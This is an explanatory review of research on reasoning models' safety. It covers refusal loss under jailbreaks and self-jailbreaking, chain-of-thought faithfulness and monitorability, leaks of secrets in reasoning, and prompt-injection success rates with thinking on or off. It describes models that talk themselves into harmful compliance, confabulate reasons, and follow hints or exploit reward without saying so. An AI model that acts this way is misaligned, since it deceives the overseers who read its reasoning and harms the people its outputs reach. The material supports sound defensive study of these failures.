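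They reply, fairly, that effort and length are related but separate. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to limit its thinking to 256 tokens, it used 433, and when the limit was 1,024, it used 735. Quadrupling the limit therefore lengthened the reasoning by only about 70%. GPT-5-mini may likewise have reasoned at length about the puzzle at every effort setting, or worked through it in the visible answer. Without token counts, its result is neither good evidence for dilution nor a refutation of it.

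Adding large amounts of harmless text to the input doesn't reliably stop models from refusing a harmful request. Fu and colleagues found that long documents made fragmented requests much harder to refuse, but had less effect on requests stated in full. Across 15 models, the share of safe responses to full requests fell only from 100% with no added text to 95% with 64,000 added tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that added text shifts agents' refusal rates unpredictably, and raises them in some models. Both studies lengthened the input, but models seem to attend more to their own reasoning, so long reasoning might have a stronger effect.

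To isolate length, researchers could start with plain harmful requests that nobody has revised against the target. They would place different amounts of the same harmless reasoning before the point where the model considers the request, then let it continue freely and record whether it refuses. They would also need comparisons at equal length:

- If puzzle work, unrelated prose and repeated filler all raised compliance as they got longer, length would be the likely cause.
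- If only puzzle work did, the effect would depend on what the model was doing.
- If the attack's prompts worked just as well with the puzzle already solved in a few lines, the disguise would explain most of their success.

Budget forcing controls the length of reasoning exactly, but it isn't enough to show whether long reasoning weakens a refusal. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), the experimenter stops the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and makes the model answer. Results on harmful requests stayed roughly flat as the budget grew. But a small budget can stop a model before it has checked the request, so the method changes both the length of the reasoning and how much of the check the model completes.

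### Alignment Collapse

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, reported a related effect that they call Alignment Collapse. The name is misleading, because their main experiment measured accuracy on mathematics and logic problems, not refusals. They added a distracting sentence to each problem or placed it within a family conversation, and calculated how much of its original accuracy the model lost. If $A$ is the accuracy on the original problems and $A'$ the accuracy on the altered ones, the loss rate is

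$\dfrac{A - A'}{A}$

These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the 2024 AIME, with the problems inside a family conversation:

| Reasoning limit | Original problems | Altered problems | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

The loss rate more than tripled, but accuracy on the altered problems still rose. Longer reasoning helped with both kinds of problem, but less when there was a distraction.

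Wu and colleagues also tested refusal on 520 harmful requests. When they stated the requests plainly, every model refused more than 99% of them, with or without reasoning. When they used three existing jailbreaks, the models refused less often with reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. The largest drop was from 92.3% to 57.4%, for Qwen3-8B against FlipAttack, which disguises the wording of a request. Reasoning may have helped the model decode the request, as it helped o1 decode a cipher in OpenAI's example, but o1 then applied its rules and refused.

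Models refused less often when the jailbreaks included an added prompt that made them reason for longer, but the size of the drop had little to do with the number of extra tokens. With one jailbreak, Llama2-7B's responses grew from 292 to 436 tokens and its rejection rate fell by 43.7 percentage points. With the same jailbreak, Qwen3-8B's responses grew from 821 to 1,948 tokens, but its rejection rate fell by only 7.5 points. The models may differ in how sensitive they are to length, but the wording of the added prompt could also be responsible.

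The proposed defence partly tests the attention explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the original input after the reasoning, so that it was close to the answer again. For Qwen3-8B, the average rejection rate across the three jailbreaks was 74.7% without reasoning and 56.8% with it. Repeating the input raised the rate with reasoning to 61.8%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. A fixed safety reminder did slightly better, at 63.6%. If the rate had fallen mainly because the model paid less attention to the request, repeating the request should probably have helped more. But repeating the input also repeats the jailbreak, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

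### Where the refusal is lost

Two groups tracked the refusal signal in models responding to harmful requests without a puzzle. Both found sudden drops, one group at the start of the reasoning and the other at the end, rather than the gradual fade expected if reasoning slowly dilutes the signal.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three R1-Distill models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The signals were fairly similar while the models read the request, but the reasoning models' signals dropped sharply at the first token they wrote. Dilution can't explain this drop, because the models hadn't done any reasoning yet. R1-Distill models usually begin with an agreeable word such as "Okay", even when they later refuse. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word instead cut the rate of unsafe answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter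 model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that the refusal signal rose during the reasoning, levelled off and then dropped at the last few tokens, where a fixed piece of text closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads brought the rate of harmful responses below 10% in poorly aligned models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so longer reasoning can make a refusal less likely even if the signal doesn't fade during the reasoning.

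Both groups tested the same two small R1-Distill models, yet one found that the refusal signal collapsed at the start and the other found that it stayed strong until the end. Yang and colleagues measured the signal using directions taken from the ordinary chat models, while Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusal from the last token of a text. The results evidently depend a good deal on how the signal is measured, and the same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' refusal component.

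Neither result rules out refusal dilution under attack. The signal may have stayed strong in Yin and colleagues' tests because reasoning about a harmful request keeps the model's attention on that request, which reasoning about a puzzle doesn't do.

Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided the problem of instruments by studying the written reasoning. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less in whether they refused, so the reasoning does affect the decision. Among requests where the outcome depended on the chain, the opening sentence often determined whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused. For a request about identity theft, the model almost always complied after one opening about trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, and always refused after another that described someone asking it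 how. But a different opening about trying to figure it out mostly led to refusal, so the effect of the wording didn't follow a simple rule.

In gpt-oss-20b, which learned to reason about safety rules through deliberative alignment, the decision formed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's reasoning, may produce text that looks like deliberation but does not fully function as deliberation. If so, the sudden drops found in R1-Distill models may be weak evidence about models with proper safety training. The comparison includes only one model with such training, which is also larger, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

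Reasoning can also make a refusal harder to undo. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused and pushed its internal state away from refusal. They varied what happened to the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Internal state pushed away from refusal? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning kept | Yes | 39–43% |
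| No reasoning | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning written during the push | Yes | 94% |
| The new reasoning, with the push removed | No | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the model, which complied much more often without it. The new reasoning had the opposite effect and led the model to comply nearly half the time, even after the push had stopped. These results come from only one small model, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning weakens refusals simply by taking up space. The reasoning's conclusion seems to matter more.

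### Refusals that fail without an attacker

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) shows that models can also argue themselves out of refusing when the user makes no attempt to deceive them. Asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other models decided that a request was hypothetical, or meant for research or fiction.

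Self-jailbreaking appeared after developers trained models to reason about mathematics, science or code. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, so it accounts for only part of the increase. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly noted in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

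Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses had any effect by having the model write a different sentence in place of an excuse. The excuses shifted the model's internal state towards compliance and made the request register as less harmful, while the replacement sentences had almost no effect. When the researchers adjusted the internal state after an excuse so that the request registered as more harmful again, the model refused more often.

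Yong and Bach set the thinking length at 500 tokens, so these failures didn't need long reasoning. Self-jailbreaking could also explain Zhao and colleagues' pilot, since one of the models that jailbroke itself, s1.1, is a close relative of the pilot model, s1-32B. Longer reasoning may have made the pilot model comply more often by giving it more opportunity to produce an excuse. This explanation and refusal dilution predict different chains of thought. Under refusal dilution, the model should gradually stop attending to the harm, whereas a self-jailbreaking model mentions the harm and explains it away.

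Yong and Bach remedied this by adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to the roughly 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train s1.1-7B. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. Repeating the pilot on this model would show whether longer reasoning still raises compliance when excuses rarely lead to it.

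## What does the written reasoning reveal to defenders and to attackers?

When a model reasons its way out of refusing a request, its justification appears in the chain of thought. If hostile text always left such a trace, developers could read the chain of thought to tell whether an attacker had steered a self-check. How well this works depends on faithfulness, which is how far the written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Attackers can sometimes read the reasoning too, and it may contain information that the answer leaves out.

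### Through the reasoning or around it

A model computes its answer from both the input and its reasoning, so hostile text in the input can affect the answer in two ways. It can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. It can also change the answer more directly, while the reasoning gives a harmless-looking justification.

Suppose the assistant files the stationery shop's newsletter under "today". If it wrote that offers ending this week are urgent, a reader could trace the mistake to the shop's false definition. If it instead wrote that the user often orders stationery, the reasoning would look sensible and the reader would have no reason to suspect the newsletter. Written reasoning can reveal an influence only if the influence passes through it. An influence can also act through the model's internal states alone, and nothing forces the model to write it down.

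The experiments with planted thoughts showed that text in the reasoning can change answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models almost always included a particular item in their answers. Inserting hints into their reasoning made that item appear 73 to 92 percentage points less often.

Models can also write a false account of why they did something. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small R1 model for a haiku about a quark while injecting the concept "antibiotic" into the model itself. In its reasoning, the model falsely wrote that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, and then it wrote a haiku about them. An outsider couldn't make this change with text, but the example shows how coherent an invented explanation can be.

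Models also invent justifications when nobody is attacking them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. It compared hemispheres in one answer, and in the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Such contradictions appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Reasoning models seldom do this on ordinary factual questions, but those questions don't include text that pushes the model towards a particular answer, as an attacker's input does.

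### The hint test

Researchers usually measure faithfulness under that kind of pressure with a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a planted cue that points to a wrong option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the cue:

$\text{faithfulness rate} = \dfrac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$

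In Anthropic's 2025 study, which used six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result from arithmetic training in which 75% of the hints were correct. The model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but seldom mentioned them.

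Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging differed.

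Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the same experiment to compare the reasoning with the final answer. Young searched each for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

The table shows both results for the five text hints. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely worked.

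| Hint | Reasoning openly relies on it (judge) | Mentioned only in the reasoning (keywords) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| Metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Someone took this answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

According to the judge, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than appeals to authority or to their own past answers. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to discuss anything ethically suspicious. The pattern is bad for defenders because the hint models acknowledged least often, the appeal to their own past answers, is also the most like forged reasoning. Both present the attacker's conclusion as the model's own.

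The gap between reasoning and answer is mostly due to the answer format. The prompt told models to select exactly one option, and many replied with a single letter, which left no room for an explanation. gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, and single-letter replies account for most omissions of that kind. A few cases are more worrying. In one, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured the correct answer to a question about diabetes and catheters, but its final answer gave a newly invented medical explanation for the wrong one.

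The keywords also make the reasoning seem more open about the hints than it is. For the hint about an earlier answer, one keyword was "consistent", which a model might use in any long chain of thought. That could explain why the keyword search found so many mentions of this hint when the judge found so few.

### Does it matter if the hint goes unmentioned?

Faithfulness rates depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Keyword matching gave a rate of 74.4%, keywords followed by a panel of models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. The two methods differ on whether a model is being open when it mentions the professor but then writes as though it had reached the answer independently. *Learning to Be Monitored*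 (2026) adds that a model may give the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, so there is no influence to report.

A more basic objection is that the test measures the wrong thing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that developers need only enough information to detect behaviour they care about, not a complete account of a model's thinking. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but when it has to work something out, it must usually do so in its written reasoning, because it has nowhere else to keep the intermediate results.

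METR gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty that gave away the answer. It counted the reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model might claim to have seen the numbers in a dream but still write that 8 times 2 is 16 and 16 plus 7 is 23. A reader can follow that calculation even though the model's account of where the numbers came from is false.

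In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three plausible failures by this standard. It also built a detector that was given the problem, the reasoning and the output, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue, with false alarms in 3.8% of the others. It did nearly as well with simple clues that models often failed to mention.

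These results are reassuring, but METR's setup made detection fairly easy. A model that suddenly produces the answer to a problem it can't solve leaves an obvious gap in its reasoning. An assistant that adopts a false definition of "urgent" doesn't have to calculate anything, so it can give a short, plausible reason for its decision without leaving such a gap. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make models use the clues reliably.

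Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found the same difference between simple and difficult hints in 11 models. They used questions the models could usually answer correctly, so following the hint meant giving up a right answer. When hints were simple, models followed them without disclosing it more often than chance, by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. When hints required calculation, the excess fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but almost always disclosed it.

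Dhoot and colleagues couldn't tell whether models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out or because having to reason about a hint made them less willing to use it. They also found that written reasoning raised Opus 4.8's accuracy on hints containing multi-digit multiplication by at most 12 percentage points, while most of the other models depended on it. As models learn to do more without writing it down, hints that now leave a trace in the written reasoning may stop doing so.

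Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many omissions make the reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. In their tests on three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

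Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the same question repeatedly. For one model with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought mentioned the professor was close to 90%. If every sample has the same chance of mentioning the professor, that chance is only about 13%. This is a poor detection rate for a defender, who has to judge the one chain of thought that led to the answer. For hints in metadata, extra samples barely helped. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, but a defender looking for an attack still needs to see the attacker's influence.

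Influence can even pass through the written reasoning without a reader being able to see it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a hint attributed to a professor without mentioning it. They put the first part of each one after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence.

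Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls and when it reconsiders, and each step can look reasonable. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when given a hint. Although "wait" doesn't always introduce a real check, the drop suggests that a hint can make a model question itself less while leaving nothing suspicious for a reader to find.

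### Cues that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, whereas a prompt injection usually arrives in a document or tool result. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models the same text either in the user's message or as a tool result. The text, such as emails or browsing history, revealed a preference, such as a political leaning. The researchers checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning stated a decision to do so.

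If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share that follow it silently is

$S = F(1 - V)$

This silent share was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It also tended to be higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

Asking models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Higher reasoning effort helped the gpt-oss models but did not clearly help DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moving from medium to high effort lowered gpt-oss-120b's silent share by 5 to 12 points.

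Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect when an answer had followed a preference. Given both the reasoning and the answer, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Removing the reasoning lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

Because a user's preference is harmless, a model may not mention that it adapted its answer to suit it. It might be more likely to mention a planted command. But a false criterion looks much more like a preference than a command, so it could well go unmentioned. Hint tests that use only the user's message probably overstate how much a defender would learn about such an attack.

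### When longer reasoning reveals more

Attackers benefit from openness for a different reason. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* points out that the original finding in favour of longer reasoning assumed that attackers see only the answer. The study tested 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and used budget forcing to hold their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, the program added "Wait" to keep it going. There were three tests:

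- **Prompt injection:** 500 tasks with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. The model should ignore it.
- **Prompt extraction:** 570 attempts by a user to obtain a secret from the system's instructions. The model should not reveal it.
- **Harmful requests:** 450 requests that the model should refuse.

The researchers first scored only the final answers, then scored the reasoning regardless of the answer. The table gives their examples of how robustness (the share of cases the model handled safely) changed from the shortest reasoning to the longest.

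| Test | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Several models: down by 20% to 40% |

The examples come from different models, but the averages across all 12 show the same pattern. Longer reasoning made final answers safer against injection and extraction and made little difference on harmful requests, while the reasoning itself became less safe in all three tests. The prompts in the injection test included a clear rule to ignore instructions in the data, and extra reasoning tends to help models follow such rules.

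The researchers call the second pattern an inverse scaling law and explain it with a simple bound. Suppose that at every token, if nothing forbidden has appeared so far, there is a chance of at least $p$ that something forbidden appears next. The chance of getting past $L$ tokens safely is then at most $(1 - p)^L$. As with an attacker's repeated attempts, the chance that something forbidden appears somewhere is therefore at least

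$1 - (1 - p)^L$

With $p = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000, this comes to about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

A reasoning chain of 16,000 tokens includes its own first 100, and a model can't take back a secret it has already written. So the number of failures can only rise with length, apart from random variation between runs. The experiments are useful mainly for measuring how much it rises.

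The bound also depends on the risk never falling below $p$, which is doubtful. A model is most likely to mention a planted instruction when it goes through its input. Once it has decided to ignore the instruction and returned to its task, the risk may fall almost to zero. If the risk were 0.0001 per token for the first 1,000 tokens and zero afterwards, the total would stay at about 9.5% however long the model reasoned. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished may keep the risk artificially high, since it has little to do but go over the same material again.

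R1-Qwen-14B's injection result doesn't fit a constant risk per token well either. A failure rate of about 10% in the first 100 tokens implies a risk of roughly 0.001 per token. At that rate, fewer than one chain in ten million would still be clean after 16,000 tokens. The reported robustness of "below 20%" presumably means that many more than that were clean. Either a falling risk or differences between prompts could explain this, and in both cases the simple formula would predict poorly at greater lengths.

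The injection test also counts some successful self-checks as failures. In the researchers' example, the task is to explain an American accounting law, and the planted instruction asks what a book is mainly made of. The test records a failure if the word "paper" appears. A model might write in its reasoning that the passage also contains a question about books, that the answer would be paper, and that it should ignore the question because it came from the data. A defender would want to see this reasoning, but it would fail the test even though the model identified and resisted the injection.

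The steepest reported fall, from about 90% to below 20%, comes from the test where a fall matters least. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who plants an instruction usually wants to change the output and gains little from a mention in the reasoning. The stationery shop also wouldn't normally see the assistant's reasoning.

### When exposure matters

Letting attackers read the reasoning matters most when their goal is to obtain information. If a user who wants a password can read the reasoning, a model that writes "The password is EnchantedEvening, so I must not reveal it" has already revealed it. Similarly, when a model refuses a harmful request, its reasoning may still contain dangerous instructions.

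Later work on private data found the same conflict between safer answers and more revealing reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that switching on Qwen3 8B's thinking reduced the share of answers that leaked protected information from 55% to 42%. But counting leaks in the reasoning as well brought the share to 65%, higher than without thinking. Rates varied widely by model: Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers but exposed them in 50% of replies when its reasoning was included, while the largest Gemma 4 model tested exposed them in only 3%.

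Telling a model to keep sensitive details out of its reasoning doesn't seem to work. The same study found that such an instruction didn't significantly reduce hidden leaks. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models had to use placeholders for sensitive details, but they still wrote at least one real detail in their reasoning in 19% to 78% of cases. This may be because a model needs to refer to a secret to work out whether it can share it. *Leaky Thoughts* also reports that removing private details from the reasoning made the models considerably less useful.

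Hiding the reasoning from users prevents most of these leaks, but not all. Some companies show users a summary instead, which can also leak secrets. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often leaked passwords in its summaries but almost never in its answers. Attackers can also try to extract the full reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* cites a competition in which people made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Although this success rate is low, one success may be enough to obtain a password.

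Hiding the reasoning gives no protection when a model can use tools while it reasons. If it sends an email halfway through its chain of thought, the email has already gone, even if the model later identifies the instruction as coming from a hostile page. Researchers tested this risk by telling open models that they could call outside services from within their reasoning, and planting instructions designed to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning avoided the unsafe call in 100% of cases with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in about 87% with 8,000 tokens.

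The test only simulated tool calls, because the models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning. The perfect score at the 100-token limit may reflect how little room that limit leaves for any call, safe or unsafe. But a failure in this test is an action rather than a mention, so the failure count measures harm better than it does in the injection test. An application can reduce the risk by checking each call before carrying it out, since a self-check at the end of the reasoning would come too late.

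## Are current models easier to hijack with thinking switched on or off?

Anthropic's test results suggest that switching thinking off would usually be a mistake for coding agents, even though a model that can act while it reasons may do damage before it has finished checking its instructions. Web-browsing agents have more often done slightly better without thinking, and the results for agents that operate a computer through its screen are mixed.

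These results compare the same model in two modes, so differences in training can't explain them.

### The same models in both modes

The figures come from system cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers that model and two older ones. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 adds four more models, and its later card for Fable 5.1 contains corrected results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

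Shade, an automated tool from the testing company Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in the coding and computer-use tests. It improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In the later cards, it makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser tests allow ten attempts per scenario, and a program checks whether the planted instruction succeeded.

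The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without any safeguards outside the model. Lower is better.

| Claude model | Coding, on | Coding, off | Computer use, on | Computer use, off | Browser, on | Browser, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3 | 31.6 | 41.8 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 16.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 28.0 | 35.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
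| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 45.3 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 50.7 | 47.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 17.4 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 31.5 | 17.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 4.9 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Opus 5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 | Unclear | Unclear |

The attacks changed between cards, so the table is better for comparing modes than models. Thinking reduced the success rate in seven of the nine coding comparisons, sometimes by a factor of three or four. In the browser tests, it increased the rate in five of seven. Most of those increases were small, but Opus 4.8's rate nearly doubled, and attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 browser environments with thinking, compared with 60 without it, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

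In the computer-use test, a single attack attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking and 20.0% without it. The news site VentureBeat contrasted the model's perfect coding result with the 17.8% rate "with extended thinking enabled", which could easily lead readers to conclude that thinking caused the problem. VentureBeat also described the two tests as using the same attack, but Anthropic had obtained a stronger attacker for computer use.

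### A mislabelled setting

Gray Swan found that some earlier results for Claude 5 models were mislabeled. The runs marked "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. The default setting had changed, so thinking stayed on unless the tester turned it off.

The correction turned an apparent tie for Opus 5 into a twentyfold advantage for thinking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model originally reported attack success rates in computer use of 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% supposedly without it. The corrected rates were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without it. The difference came from only a few scenarios, as the attacker broke one of the 14 with thinking and four without it.

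The mistake also allows a comparison of two thinking modes. On computer use, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 2.25% of the time with extended thinking, 6.04% with adaptive thinking and 4.86% with no thinking. The gap between the two thinking modes was larger than the gap between extended thinking and no thinking. Sonnet 5 may have often chosen not to think in adaptive mode, or differences of a few percentage points may be common with only 14 scenarios. Either way, developers can't assume that all thinking modes offer the same protection.

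The browser entries for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are unclear for a related reason. Their cards give nearly equal results for the two modes: 0.93% and 1.01% for Sonnet 5, and 3.70% and 4.30% for Opus 5. But Anthropic ran these tests in its Claude Cowork product and later wrote that thinking can't be disabled there, so both sets of runs may have used thinking.

### One attempt or two hundred

Counting how many scenarios the attacker ever broke gives a more favourable view of thinking. These are the percentages of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, again without outside safeguards:

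| Claude model | Coding, on | Coding, off | Computer use, on | Computer use, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 42.9 | 64.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 60.0 | 92.5 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 57.5 | 95.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 28.6 | 50.0 |
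| Opus 5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 7.1 | 28.6 |

Thinking lowered the percentage in 14 of the 18 comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in two. Many of the computer-use gaps amount to only one or two scenarios, and the 18 results aren't independent because the models faced many of the same scenarios. Still, the pattern is more consistent than in the first table.

The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken can disagree because successes cluster in certain scenarios. If attempts on Opus 4.8 were independent and each succeeded 7.03% of the time, 200 attempts at each coding scenario would almost certainly break all of them. But 17 of the 40 scenarios were never broken with thinking on, compared with two with it off. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others.

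On computer use, thinking raised the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 6.2% to 7.1% but reduced the number of broken scenarios from nine to seven. Each of the 14 scenarios supplies 7.1% of the attempts, so a single scenario in which every attack worked would be enough to produce a 7.1% rate. Thinking could therefore raise the average by making one bad scenario worse while protecting the model in several others.

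Thinking seems to help more against an attacker who wants something from a particular company and can keep trying than against one who sends a single email to thousands of people. The persistent attacker cares more about whether any attempt will ever work, while the mass emailer cares mostly about the success rate per attempt.

### When the attacker improves

The attacker's strength also affects how much thinking seems to help. Anthropic has twice reported results for a weaker and a stronger version of Shade on the same kind of task. The table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded.

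| Model and task | Weaker attacker, on | Weaker attacker, off | Stronger attacker, on | Stronger attacker, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, computer use | 0.0 | 0.7 | 28.0 | 35.4 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3 | 0.15 | 19.5 | 40.3 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.7 | 3.6 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

With thinking on, the weaker computer-use attacker never hijacked Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, even over 200 attempts. With thinking off, it eventually succeeded in 28.6% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 7.1% for Opus 4.6. Against the stronger attacker, thinking lowered the attacker's success rate per attempt on Opus 4.6 by only about a tenth. A developer who saw only the first test would greatly overestimate how well thinking protects a model.

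Sonnet 5 shows the opposite pattern. Thinking made almost no difference against the weaker attacker, which nearly always failed, but halved the stronger attacker's success rate. This is partly because a large difference can't appear when almost all attacks fail, or almost all succeed, in both modes. Sonnet 5's results against the stronger attacker fall between those extremes, so they are more informative than Opus 5's, where the attacker broke all 40 scenarios in both modes.

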